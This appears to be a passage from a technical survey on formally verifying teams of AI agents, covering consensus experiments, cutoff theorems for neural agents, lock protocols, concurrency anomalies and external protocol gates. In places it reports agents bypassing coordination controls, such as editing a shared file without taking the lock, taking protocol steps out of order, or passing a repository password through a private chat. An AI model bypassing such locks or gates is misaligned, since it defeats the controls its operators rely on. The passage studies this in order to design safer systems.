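Verification is well suited to another of the failures they found. In scenarios with group orders and bookings, one user made a request that affected the others, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that finalized the order had been sent this request in 94–99% of runs, but had it in context when finalizing in only 47–67%. If a template has separate states for "sent" and "read", an agent can finalize the order between them, and a search with two agents would find this fault. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 73.1% honoured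 the request with a runtime check that made agents read their messages before finalizing, compared with 45.5% without it.

Identical agents can also reduce a group's performance by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided their requests between two services. The group could complete all eight available jobs if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. For two of the models, groups did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, even though individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases. Knowing how often one agent makes each choice is therefore not enough to predict how well the group will do.

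### Agreement as groups grow

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen, and each saw everyone's proposals. A fixed rule such as "adopt the lowest initial proposal" would have produced agreement in one round. Yet the agents, which ran on two small Qwen3 models, reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

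Most failures were liveness failures, because the groups ran out of time. With the larger model, the share of runs that succeeded fell from 75.4% when the prompt did not mention malicious agents to 59.1% when it warned that there might be some, although there were none.

Classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm can reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of participants are malicious. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents can fail to agree even when the malicious share is well below this limit. The guarantee applies to agents that follow the algorithm, which these agents did not. Adding classical filters around the agents restored agreement in networks where all agents were connected.

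De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested larger groups. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, one random agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose again. For most models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the average opinion, which ranges from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. They found that a group of N agents agrees quickly if β is above roughly (ln N)/2.

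Under the formula, an agent in a unanimous group switches to the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). When β is (ln N)/2, this equals 1/(1 + N), or about one switch for every N choices. With more agents, someone is more likely to break the agreement, so the majority force β has to be higher. But for most models, the measured β fell as the group grew. It dropped below (ln N)/2 at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still well above (ln N)/2 at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

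### Why an observed threshold is not a cutoff

These thresholds are estimates of the size at which typical behaviour changes, and unlike a cutoff, they don't come with a proof about every larger system. So the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not rule out a change at 2,000 agents, and a successful test with 20 Llama agents does not mean that 200 would agree.

The two can differ even for the same agents. According to the fitted formula, an agent always has some chance of choosing either opinion, so a nondeterministic template has to allow both choices at every step. Two questions then have the same answers for all groups of two or more:

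- Can the group reach agreement? Yes, because everyone may happen to choose the same opinion.
- Must it reach agreement? No, because two agents may keep choosing different opinions forever.

The cutoff for both questions is therefore 2. This is correct, but it does not reflect that agreement among Llama agents becomes rare once there are around 30 of them. Above that size, agreement is still possible, but the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

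The experiment also shows that a process description can change with the group size n, not only over time. Each agent's prompt listed everyone else's opinion, so larger groups had longer prompts, and the same majority usually had less influence in them. A template with exact probabilities would have to be different for each group size. The nondeterministic template can stay the same because it omits the probabilities, but without them it cannot show where the threshold is.

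Some verification methods compute an emergence threshold from a mathematical model of the agents. If that model is accurate, the threshold can support a proof about all larger groups. A threshold estimated from tests applies only to the AI model, prompt and task tested. In this experiment, changing only the AI model raised the threshold from about 30 agents to more than 1,000.

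## What has been proved for arbitrarily many neural agents

An emergence threshold for a claim is a number of agents such that the claim holds for every system with at least that many agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows how to compute such thresholds for agents that each contain a neural network. Earlier methods could handle a fixed number of neural agents, or any number of agents without neural networks, but not any number of neural agents.

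### A network that perceives and code that acts

In the template, a neural network turns an agent's situation into a percept, a short description such as "willing to guard". Ordinary code then determines which actions the percept allows and what each action does. An agent's state consists of its private data and its current percept.

All agents act together in rounds:

1. Each agent chooses one of the actions that its state allows.
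2. The code updates every agent's private data, and the environment changes too.
3. Each agent's network reads the agent's updated state and the environment's state, and produces a new percept.

The choice of action is nondeterministic, but the network is a fixed function, so two agents with the same input always get the same percept.

An agent's update can depend on its own action, the environment's action, and the set of actions that all the agents took in that round. The set does not record who took an action or how many did. If agents 1, 2 and 3 guard and agent 4 rests, the set is {guard, rest}, the same as if only agent 4 had guarded. An agent can react to somebody guarding or to nobody guarding, but not to agent 4 guarding or to two agents guarding. In the cutoff theorems for guarded protocols, where "guards" are conditions on transitions, a protocol could use "some" guards or "every"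 guards but not both. This model allows both kinds of reaction, but claims about it are limited to a fixed number of rounds.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a guarding game. Each agent in a colony starts with a health of 3 and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points of health when it guards and gains 1 when it rests while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. An agent dies permanently when its health reaches 0. The network decides whether an agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, and any other living agent can only rest.

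### The zero-one agent

Suppose a claim is about m agents, such as that agents 1 and 2 can both survive. The method keeps those m agents and replaces all the others, however many there are, with a single "zero-one" agent. For each state of the template, this agent records only whether at least one of the replaced agents is in it. Its own state is therefore a set of template states.

For example, suppose that the network makes an agent volunteer whenever its health is at least 3. All agents start at 3, so the zero-one agent starts with the set {3}. If some agents guard and others rest, the set becomes {1, 4}. In the next round, the agents at 1 rest and rise to 2. Some of those at 4 guard and fall to 2, and the others stay at 4, the maximum, which gives {2, 4}. If the agents at 4 again split between guarding and resting, the next set is {2, 3, 4}. The same sets describe a colony of ten agents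 or ten million.

Discarding the numbers can create behaviour that no real population has. For example, if agents can leave an idle state but never return to it, the zero-one agent can let some of them leave in every round, forever, and still record that at least one is idle. A real population of n agents has no idle agents left after at most n such rounds. But for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population still has idle agents at the end, so the abstraction is exact for claims about a fixed number of rounds.

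### What the simulation theorems prove

One system simulates another for b rounds if it can match everything the other does, round by round, for that long. Let S(n) be the system with n agents, and let Ŝ(m) be the abstract system with m ordinary agents and the zero-one agent. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three theorems:

- Ŝ(m) simulates S(n) for every n ≥ m + 1 and every number of rounds.
- For every b there is some n for which S(n) simulates Ŝ(m) for b rounds.
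- S(n′) simulates S(n) whenever n′ > n ≥ m, for every number of rounds.

The abstract system can match any real population by recording which states the other agents occupy. The set of actions is the same in both systems, so agents 1 to m react the same way.

To match the abstract system, a real population needs enough agents to fill every state the zero-one agent occupies. If no state allows more than *a* actions, *aᵇ* extra agents are enough for *b* rounds, because a group of that size can split into *a* equal parts in each round and still have an agent in every part. With two actions and five rounds, that is 32 extra agents.

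A larger population can match a smaller one because each added agent can copy everything an existing agent does. The copy starts in the same state and its network gets the same inputs, so it always has the same percept. Its actions don't change the set of actions, because they are already in it. The same copying argument proves monotonicity for guarded protocols, and both proofs require identical agents. Language models don't always return the same output for the same input, but the argument would still hold if the template listed every possible output, since the copy could then produce the same output as the original.

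The theorems have different consequences for two kinds of claim. An "on all paths" claim is a guarantee, for example that agents 1 and 2 will be alive after k rounds whatever anyone does. If such a claim holds in one system, it holds in every system that the first one simulates, so it is enough to check Ŝ(m). If the claim holds there, it holds for every population of at least m + 1 agents, and m + 1 is an emergence threshold. If it fails there, it also fails for some real population. Adding agents in this model can destroy a guarantee but never create one, so the claim fails for every larger population too, and no threshold exists.

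An "on some path" claim is about what is possible, for example that agents 1 and 2 can both be alive after k rounds if everyone makes the right choices. These claims carry over in the other direction, from a system to every system that simulates it. The method finds the smallest n for which S(n) simulates Ŝ(m) for the required number of rounds, then checks S(n). If the claim holds there, n is an emergence threshold. Otherwise there is none. Adding agents can therefore make new outcomes possible, but it cannot guarantee an outcome that was not already guaranteed in a smaller population.

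The claims all concern what is true after exactly k rounds. The cutoff proofs for guarded protocols had to exclude claims about the next step because adding a process changed the timing of a run. Here every agent acts in every round, so adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the timing.

### Results for the guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a colony of four agents that all shared it, so each agent learned to play against exact copies of itself. The network has one input, the agent's health, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and two outputs that estimate the value of resting and guarding. If it is fully connected, it has 38 parameters. The researchers then kept the network fixed during verification.

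The first claim is that any two agents can both be alive after k rounds:

∀ i ≠ j: EXᵏ(aliveᵢ ∧ aliveⱼ)

EXᵏ means "on some path, after k rounds". The results, with the time each check took, were:

| Agents in the colony | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes (0.09 s) | No (1.46 s) | No (5.49 s) | No (61.47 s) |
| 3 | Yes (0.13 s) | Yes (0.30 s) | Yes (0.52 s) | Yes (133.28 s) |
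| 6 | Yes (5.09 s) | Yes (17.58 s) | Over an hour | Over an hour |

The emergence threshold is therefore 2 for two rounds and 3 for three to five rounds. The six-agent checks that timed out were not needed, because the three-agent results cover all larger colonies.

Simple arithmetic explains the threshold. If two agents take turns guarding, each loses 2 points and gains only 1 in every two rounds. Their health goes from (3, 3) to (1, 4) to (2, 2), and then neither can guard without dying. With three agents, each guards once and rests twice in every three rounds, which balances exactly:

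(3, 3, 3) → (1, 4, 4) → (2, 2, 4) → (3, 3, 2) → (1, 4, 3) → (2, 2, 4) → …

The last state shown repeats an earlier one, so three agents could repeat this cycle forever if the network volunteers at 3 and 4. The published proof covers only the first five rounds.

The second claim is that two agents, or three, will be alive after k rounds on all paths. It fails after one round, because all the agents may rest, and then they all lose 3 points and die. Training could not have prevented this, because the template makes every agent a volunteer at the start and allows volunteers to rest.

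Forcing volunteers to guard would not help either. All the agents would guard in the first round and fall to 1. In the second round, they would die whether they all guarded or all rested. The colony survives only if agents in the same state act differently, and an anonymous template cannot guarantee this. A rota could, but it requires agents with distinct roles.

Checking the guarantee was slow even though the guarantee failed. With three ordinary agents and the zero-one agent, the check took 1.75 seconds for one round and 2,197 seconds for five. The checks for three and six rounds exceeded the one-hour limit, as they did with two ordinary agents. The guarantee must still fail in those rounds, because it fails after one round and dead agents stay dead. But the timeouts show that the running time can be long and hard to predict even for a network with 38 parameters.

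### Robot swarms and probabilities

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) had already used the idea of recording only which states are occupied, for robots that are "behaviourally identical and relatively simple". These robots can move one at a time, so when one leaves a state, the abstract model has to allow for the state being either empty or still occupied. A claim that holds in the abstract model holds for every larger swarm. If the claim fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model allows robots to keep leaving a state forever without emptying it. The paper also gives a condition under which a particular swarm size is a cutoff.

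In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) later added probabilities and asked what a group of agents can achieve against any number of others. Agents again observe only the set of actions, and any agent may do nothing without the others noticing, so extra opponents can never improve the group's chances. The abstract model gives a lower limit on those chances. For claims about a fixed number of rounds, the chances get arbitrarily close to this limit as the population grows.

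Their example is an agent that has 15 rounds to get three messages through, with a choice of four channels. A message arrives with probability 0.4 on a free channel and 0.1 on a jammed one. Without opponents, the agent succeeds with probability

1 − Σᵢ₌₀² C(15, i) · 0.4ⁱ · 0.6¹⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.97

Four opponents can jam all four channels, leaving none for a fifth to jam. Jamming all four replaces 0.4 with 0.1 and 0.6 with 0.9, which reduces the result to about 0.18. The tool found the upper and lower limits in about five seconds, while checking the five-agent system directly took about 450 seconds.

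Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), allowed several templates and let agents move one at a time. They knew of no cutoffs for systems with probabilities. If the probability of an event stays below a bound in their abstract model, it also stays below that bound in every larger swarm. Their procedure may end without an answer, because exceeding the bound in the abstract model doesn't establish anything about those swarms. In a model of foraging robots, they proved that the probability of delivering food in fewer than four steps is at most 25% for any number of robots. Each step in that model is usually a move by a single robot, so extra robots do not speed up the search.

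In another of their examples, the bound is correct but useless. Robots move along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have a sensor whose reading can be off by up to two units in either direction, with all five values equally likely. They stop at a reading of 20 or more and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At 18 units, one reading in five is 20. If each of n robots takes one reading there, the chance that at least one signals too early is

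1 − 0.8ⁿ

This probability is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven, and it approaches 100% as n grows. The abstract model therefore gives a maximum probability of 1 that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target. The same will happen with AI agents whenever each has some independent chance of an error and a single error is enough to cause a failure. In that case, a useful bound for every n requires a system that tolerates individual errors.

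In principle, methods like these could find thresholds that a purely nondeterministic template misses, such as the group size at which agreement among Llama agents becomes rare. But they require the probability of every step to be known in advance and to be the same for every group size n. De Marzo and colleagues found that for most language models, the majority's influence on each agent weakened as the group grew.

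### The distance to language-model agents

The agents in the guarding game differ from language-model agents in most of the ways that matter to the proof:

| | Guarding game | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 38 parameters and one input | Billions of parameters and up to a million tokens of input |
| Weights | Fixed and identical for all agents | Replaced in updates, and sometimes trained separately |
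| Output of the network | One of three percepts | Free text |
| Information about other agents | The set of actions taken in a round | Names, messages and past behaviour |
| Timing | All agents act in rounds | Each agent acts at its own pace |
| Length of the runs checked | At most six rounds | Often hundreds of actions |

The theorems would hold for any fixed function in place of the network, whatever its size, but a large network is an obstacle to the check that follows. The guarding template has five levels of health and three percepts, which makes 15 states and 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible non-empty sets of states for the zero-one agent. A language-model agent with 10^1,000,000 contexts would have about 2 to the power of 10^1,000,000 sets. The solver also has to encode the network as linear constraints, once for each agent and round.

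Frozen weights matter most when a larger population has to match a smaller one. An added agent that was trained separately may get a different percept from the same input, and then it can't follow the agent it is supposed to copy. Updating all agents at once is less of a problem because the environment can store the version number, as process A could in a guarded protocol.

Anonymity is harder to arrange, because agents in a Claude Code team or on Moltbook can tell each other apart. If agent 3 reacts differently to agent 57 than to others, the set of actions no longer includes everything that affects agent 3, and the zero-one agent cannot represent the rest of the population. The model also excludes counting, so it can represent a vote or a rule that requires two reviewers only if the environment keeps the count. Even then, the environment receives only the set of actions in each round, so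 it cannot distinguish two identical simultaneous votes from one.

Some harnesses could come closer to the template than the table suggests. A developer could restrict the model's output to a short list of percepts, let ordinary code carry out the actions, and run the agents in rounds. The theorems would then apply, but someone would still have to establish which percepts the model can produce in each situation. A verifier could avoid that question by assuming that any percept can occur in any situation, but the proof would then ignore everything the network has learned.

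Claims about unlimited time are undecidable even for a fixed number of neural agents, so the limit on the number of rounds comes from the neural network as well as from the abstraction. Hosseini and colleagues give partial methods for such claims, but these require a fixed number of agents. Kouvaros and colleagues left the case of agents that act at their own pace to future work.

### Verification of language-model teams in 2026

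Research on verifying language-model agents has mostly dealt with single agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies published between 2022 and May 2026, of which two verify multi-agent systems. One, which checks how a language model assigns tasks to factory robots, combines all the robots into a single automaton. The other, AgentVerify, uses a single finite-state machine. Neither treats the agents as separate processes running at the same time or proves anything for an arbitrary number of them. The survey found no general framework for verifying a multi-agent system from proofs about its parts.

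These counts may be somewhat low. The survey's own repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant studies that the original search had missed. None of the survey's eight search phrases mentions multi-agent systems or parameterized verification, and it excluded work without language models, which rules out the guarding game. The survey is therefore good evidence that the two fields have had little contact, but weaker evidence that nobody has tried to combine them.

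The survey also gives a reason why methods for one agent do not simply extend to several. For a single agent, the time to check a branching-time claim is polynomial in the size of the agent's model. For several agents running concurrently, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, so the time probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Whether a group of agents can force an outcome is undecidable if they remember everything and cannot observe each other's internal states, which the survey describes as the realistic case for language models. For multi-agent verification, it proposes verifying the protocols through which agents communicate and giving each agent an assume-guarantee contract.

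## Replacing each agent by a small nondeterministic template

The proofs for arbitrarily many neural agents need a small network that all the agents share. Another approach leaves the network out of the proof and represents each agent by a small nondeterministic template T. T allows everything an agent might do at its interface, meaning the behaviour that other agents and shared resources can observe or be affected by. If a safety property holds for any number of copies of T, and each agent does only what T allows, then the property also holds for the agents, even if they run on different models, keep different memories and change as they run.

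### Simulation

The required relation between an agent and T is simulation, which the proofs for neural agents also used. Namjoshi and Trefler (2018), in *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus*, define it through a correspondence between the states of two processes. For an agent A and a template T, the conditions are:

- A's initial state corresponds to an initial state of T.
- Corresponding states agree on every fact that the property mentions.
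- If state s of A corresponds to state t of T, and A can step from s to s′, then T can step from t to some t′ that corresponds to s′.

If such a correspondence exists, T simulates A. The state s includes the agent's context, memory, tools and weights, while T may have only three states. Most of an agent's steps, such as generating a token, change nothing that T tracks, so T stays in the same state. Namjoshi and Trefler's looser definition allows such steps.

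If T's steps have guards, corresponding states must also agree on whatever the guards test, and the guard on T's step must be true whenever the agent can take the matching step.

Now suppose that T simulates each of the agents A₁, …, Aₙ, and that they act one at a time. Any run of the agents can then be matched by n copies of T:

1. Every agent starts in a state that corresponds to T's initial state, so the copies can start in matching states.
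2. When agent i takes a step, T has a matching step from the state of copy i.
3. If that step has a guard, the guard depends only on the tracked states of the other agents. The other copies are in the same tracked states, so copy i can take the step too.
4. Nobody else moves, so all the states still correspond, and the argument repeats for the next step.

If the agents ever violated a safety property, the copies would violate it in the matching run. Writing Tⁿ for n copies of T and φ for the property, this gives

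(for all n: Tⁿ ⊨ φ) ⇒ (for all n: A₁‖…‖Aₙ ⊨ φ)

The left side is an ordinary parameterized question about identical finite processes, so the cutoff and symmetry theorems apply to it. The proofs of these theorems may use runs that no real agent could follow, such as one in which a copy waits in the same state forever. The argument is still sound, because we use only the result that no run of the copies is bad.

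The proof also applies if an agent's steps change during a run, for example because a developer replaces its weights, as long as T has a match for everything the new version does.

### What the template must include

T has to track every state that appears in a guard or the property. Suppose an agent may merge a draft only if another agent is reviewing, but T has a single state, busy, for both drafting and reviewing. The busy state does not determine whether the guard is true, so the third step of the argument fails. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives examples of other facts a model may need to track, such as whether a user has logged in and whether an agent has exceeded its budget.

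The model must also include every channel through which one agent can change another's tracked state or bypass a guard. A private chat between two agents may be safe to leave out if it only influences their choices, because T already allows every choice. But if agent 1 uses the chat to send agent 2 its password for the repository, agent 2 can write without holding the lock, and T has no step that matches that write.

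Messages in transit are easy to overlook. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a protocol for processor caches to documents that agents share. Each agent's copy of a document is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid, and when one agent writes, the other copies become invalid. Parakhin argues that safety results for the cache protocol carry over to agents, but only for these four stable states. An agent may keep using an old copy until the notice of a write arrives, and a proof about the stable states does not cover that interval.

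Finally, the property must be a claim about all runs. T may have a run in which every draft gets merged even if real agents can't produce one. Liveness properties are also claims about all runs, but they require certain steps to eventually happen. Simulation doesn't guarantee this, because it only ensures that T can match whatever steps an agent takes, and the agent may take none.

### The repository lock with language-model agents

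In the earlier lock template, an agent is idle, trying or editing, and it may start editing only if every other agent is idle or trying. Suppose language-model agents use this lock. An ordinary program, the lock server, records which agents are waiting and which agent holds the lock, and the repository accepts changes only from the holder. An agent counts as editing if the server lists it as the holder, as trying if the server lists it as waiting, and as idle otherwise.

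To show that the template simulates the agents, we only need to examine the server and the repository's access rules. The earlier search of three copies, with its 20 reachable combinations, then proves that no two agents ever edit at the same time. This holds for any number of agents, whatever models they run on, and even if some try to cheat, provided they cannot bypass the server.

That condition can fail in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let its agents coordinate through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents sometimes changed the file without taking the lock. The template has no such step, so a proof about it would not have applied to those agents.

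Mutual exclusion also does not ensure that the edits are good. In Carlini's compiler experiment, lock files stopped two agents from claiming the same task, but new features and fixes often broke code that had worked before. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. A lock on task files cannot prevent this if agents edit the same code under different task names, because mutual exclusion then applies only to the task files.

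The liveness property, that every waiting agent eventually gets to edit, does not carry over either, because its proof used fairness to conclude that an editing agent eventually releases the lock. Lin reports that Cursor's agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and that even when locking worked correctly, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. An accurate template for agents that may not release the lock must allow a copy to keep editing forever, which makes the liveness property false with just two agents.

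### A lock that expires

The solution is for the server to start a timer whenever it grants the lock, and to take the lock back if the agent hasn't released it when time runs out. The template keeps the same states and steps, but now either the agent or the server can cause the step from editing to idle. The fairness assumption is then about a timer, and is much easier to justify than one about a language model.

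The server must also grant the lock fairly, for example in the order of requests, so that every waiting agent gets its turn. With 20 agents and a limit of ten minutes, an agent waits for at most 19 others, or 190 minutes plus the time the server takes to pass the lock on.

The cutoff for fair runs covers only runs in which every process keeps taking steps, but a real agent may finish its work and stay idle. Adding a step that goes from idle to idle and changes nothing lets the proof cover such agents.

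An expiring lock can break mutual exclusion if the repository doesn't know about the expiry. Agent 1 may still be generating a long output when its lock expires, then try to write after agent 2 has received the lock. To prevent this, the server can number its grants. If agent 1 had grant 41 and agent 2 now has grant 42, the repository rejects any change that carries the number 41. Agent 1 then corresponds to the template's idle state, even if its context still contains the message that it holds the lock. Its rejected changes have no effect, so the safety proof still applies.

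This guarantees each agent a turn but not enough time to finish. If an edit takes 15 minutes and the limit is 10, the agent can get turn after turn without completing it. The repository should also accept only complete changes, or an agent whose turn expires could leave half an edit behind.

### False alarms and refinement

T may allow behaviour that no real population shows, just as the zero-one agent can keep leaving a state without emptying it. A check can therefore find a violation that could never happen.

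Suppose agents use one lock for code and another for documentation, and T lets them take the two in either order. A search with two copies finds a deadlock in which each copy holds one lock and waits for the other. This is a false alarm if the harness always takes the code lock first for any agent that needs both. In that case, we can remove the step in which a copy holding the documentation lock asks for the code lock, and run the search again. A copy that holds the documentation lock now never waits, so the deadlock is gone.

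In other cases, we have to split a state. Suppose that T has a single editing state, and the check finds a run in which an agent merges untested code. If the harness blocks merges until the tests have passed, this is a false alarm. It arises because T uses the same state for agents that have tested their code and agents that have not. We can remove it by splitting the editing state into two, untested and tested.

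Repeating this process is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Each split makes the next check larger. For "some" guards and a claim about one agent, splitting one state of a four-state template into two raises the cutoff from six copies to seven and the number of joint states from 4⁶ = 4,096 to 5⁷ = 78,125.

With ordinary software, you can usually tell whether a violation is real, but with a language model this is much harder. The model might take the code lock first in a thousand tests and still do otherwise in an untested context. Removing that step from the template because of those tests would make the proof depend on the model continuing to behave as it did in them. If only a prompt rules out the bad behaviour, it is safer to treat the violation as real and change the system.

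Sometimes a violation found by the model checker is a real fault in the protocol. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for teams of three to seven agents. Wherever an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for revisions, the protocol has an explicit branch. A model checker explored every branch under every schedule, and the language model used any violations the checker found to repair the protocol. In one protocol, a developer could lock the repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent running the tests could lock the build server while waiting for the repository. Both were following their instructions, so the right response was to change the protocol. After the repair, neither agent needed both locks.

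### Templates that are too loose or too tight

The loosest template lets an agent take any step at any time. It simulates every agent, but it is useless for proving anything about the lock, because without the guard three copies can reach all 27 combinations of states, including the seven with two or three editors.

Even a well-chosen template doesn't represent how competent or well-behaved the agents are. The lock template uses the same editing state for an agent that is fixing a bug and one that is deleting the tests. Anything we prove with the template must therefore be true of the worst agent it allows. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) sets the same standard for what it calls a safety envelope, requiring every state that an agent can reach under any policy it might generate to be safe.

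T also omits the content of messages if it records only that an agent has sent or read one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that messages between language models can drift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. A template without the content would represent a faithful exchange and a garbled one as the same run.

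Requiring good conduct in the template T makes useful properties easier to prove, but real agents may then do things T doesn't allow. Suppose T requires every agent to run the tests before releasing the lock. It follows that no agent releases untested code, but this is false of the real team if even one agent skips the tests.

All 48 protocols in *TraceFix* passed a model checker, 30 of them at the first attempt, so none had a reachable deadlock within the limits of the check. The researchers then gave each agent its part of the protocol as a prompt. A monitor checked that agents used only the permitted channels, messages and locks, but it did not check the order of their steps. With GPT-5 mini, 8.8% of 432 runs still ended in deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order.

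Checking the protocols still helped. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, deadlock or livelock occurred in 14.1% of runs with protocols that had passed the check and in 31.1% of runs with protocols that had not. This is evidence that agents often follow a good protocol, but a proof holds only if they always follow it. T should therefore forbid only steps that software outside the model can block.

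### Agents that read, generate and write

Khan's model in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* applies this approach to agents that share a memory and a list of tools. It is written in TLA⁺, a language that describes systems as states and steps. An agent's operation has three phases:

- read: the agent records the contents of some memory cells and the current list of tools
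- generate: the language model works out what to write and which tools to use, while other agents may act
- write: all the agent's changes to the memory take effect at once

Generation can take minutes, and what the agent has read may change in the meantime. Khan defines four anomalies that can result from operations like these:

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a cell between an agent's read and its write | An agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June |
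| Phantom tool | A tool disappears while the agent is planning to use it | An agent calls a tool that an administrator has just removed |
| Causal cascade | An operation survives although it relied on one that the system cancelled | An agent's result remains after a supervisor has withdrawn the plan behind it |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent gave | A website sends visitors to a database that does not exist yet |

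Stale generation, for example, occurs when agent i reads a cell, agent j writes to it, and then i finishes its own operation:

readᵢ < writeⱼ < writeᵢ, and the value i read ≠ the value j wrote

An accurate snapshot of the memory does not prevent this, because the data can change after the agent reads it. The system must either lock the data until the agent has finished or check before the write that nothing has changed.

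Khan assumes that generation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's test showed that outputs can vary even at temperature 0. But Khan's proofs do not use the assumption, because the model lets an agent write any value, whatever it has read. The model therefore covers agents whose outputs vary, as long as they follow the three phases.

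Determinism matters for judging whether an anomaly did harm. If an agent would have made the same decision with the new data, the stale read was harmless. Khan tested this by giving agents the same context with only the stale value updated. In a controlled task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, it changed in all 43 cases for agents reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for agents resolving a ticket, and in none of 100 for agents writing a definition. These alarms correctly report a stale read, but many of those reads were harmless.

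The tests included 700 scripted traces and 300 sessions with GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of the sessions for three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks to produce very different rates, so the rates do not show how common the problem is in practice. Stale generation never occurred in 600 traces from a public collection of multi-agent runs.

Khan also compared three ways of handling shared memory, in 900 sessions each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-4o, locking eliminated stale generation in all three kinds of task, but it raised the cost of the three-agent task by about 62%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised that task's cost by 124%.

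The reordering problem also appeared in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. LangGraph starts all the tool calls in a batch at once, so a fast call can take effect before a slower one that should precede it. This happened in 24 of 33 batches, although the tools' effects and delays were simulated. The conversation record always listed the calls in the intended order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the reordering. Running the calls one after another eliminated the problem.

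### Two agents or any number

Khan found the anomalies with TLC, the model checker for TLA⁺, using at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations. Each anomaly can also occur in a larger system, because the extra agents can stay idle. But finding no anomaly with two agents does not rule one out with three, and Khan does not prove a cutoff. One search with three agents passed 150 million states without finishing in its ten-minute limit.

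Other work from 2026 has similar limits. Parakhin checked the document protocol for three agents, which took about 2,400 states. In *TraceFix*, a task with a shared codebase had 525 states for three agents, about 33,000 for five and 2.1 million for seven. Each extra agent multiplies the number of states by roughly eight, so at that rate 20 agents would have about 10¹⁸. The cutoff theorems do not apply directly to these protocols, because each agent has its own name and program.

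Khan's second set of proofs does not have this limit. They use Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust, to show that no step can break certain invariants, such as each memory cell having at most one lock holder. The proofs do not fix the number of agents, so they appear to cover any number, much like the invariance method of Sánchez and Sánchez.

Khan also proved that the abstract model of the lock simulates a more detailed model of the Rust program:

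detailed step (c, c′) ⇒ abstract step (α(c), α(c′))

The function α gives the abstract state for each detailed state c, so this is the third condition for simulation. Such a proof is feasible because it concerns the software that manages the memory, and the language model appears only as a source of arbitrary values. The proof still assumes that Rust's basic locks work correctly when several threads use them at once. Khan checked a version of that assumption for two, three and four threads, and left liveness as an open question.

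## Enforcing the interaction protocol from outside the agent

A template should forbid only the steps that software outside the model can block. A protocol gate is software that sits between the model and its tools to block these steps. It records the agent's current state in the protocol and, before each call to the model, offers the model only the tools for actions that are legal in that state. If the model calls another tool anyway, the gate returns an error without running the tool.

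The gate makes the template true of the agent, and nobody has to inspect the model. Write the agent's full state as (x, m, s), with context x, memory m and the protocol state s that the gate records. Let this state correspond to the state s of the template. The conditions for simulation then hold:

- The gate starts every agent in the template's initial state.
- Corresponding states agree on s, and the property mentions nothing else.
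- When the model generates text or writes a note, x and m change but s does not. When an action takes effect, s changes along one of the template's steps, because the gate rejects all other actions.

None of this depends on the weights, the prompt or anything the agent has learned. A safety proof that holds for any number of copies of the template therefore applies to the agents too, even after a developer replaces the model. Someone has to check the gate's code rather than the agents'.

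The argument requires only that the gate reject illegal calls. Hiding illegal tools helps in practice because a model rarely calls a tool it can't see, so it wastes fewer steps. *Strabo* (2026) describes a gate of this kind called Peach. A developer gives Peach a protocol and the agent's role, and Peach returns the actions the agent may currently perform. An attempted action can still fail if it conflicts with another agent's action.

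### Concordat

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library that builds the gate from the agent's own code. The programmer writes the agent as a class, with one method for each tool, and marks each method with the state in which it is legal and the state to which it leads. From these marks the library derives a protocol

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

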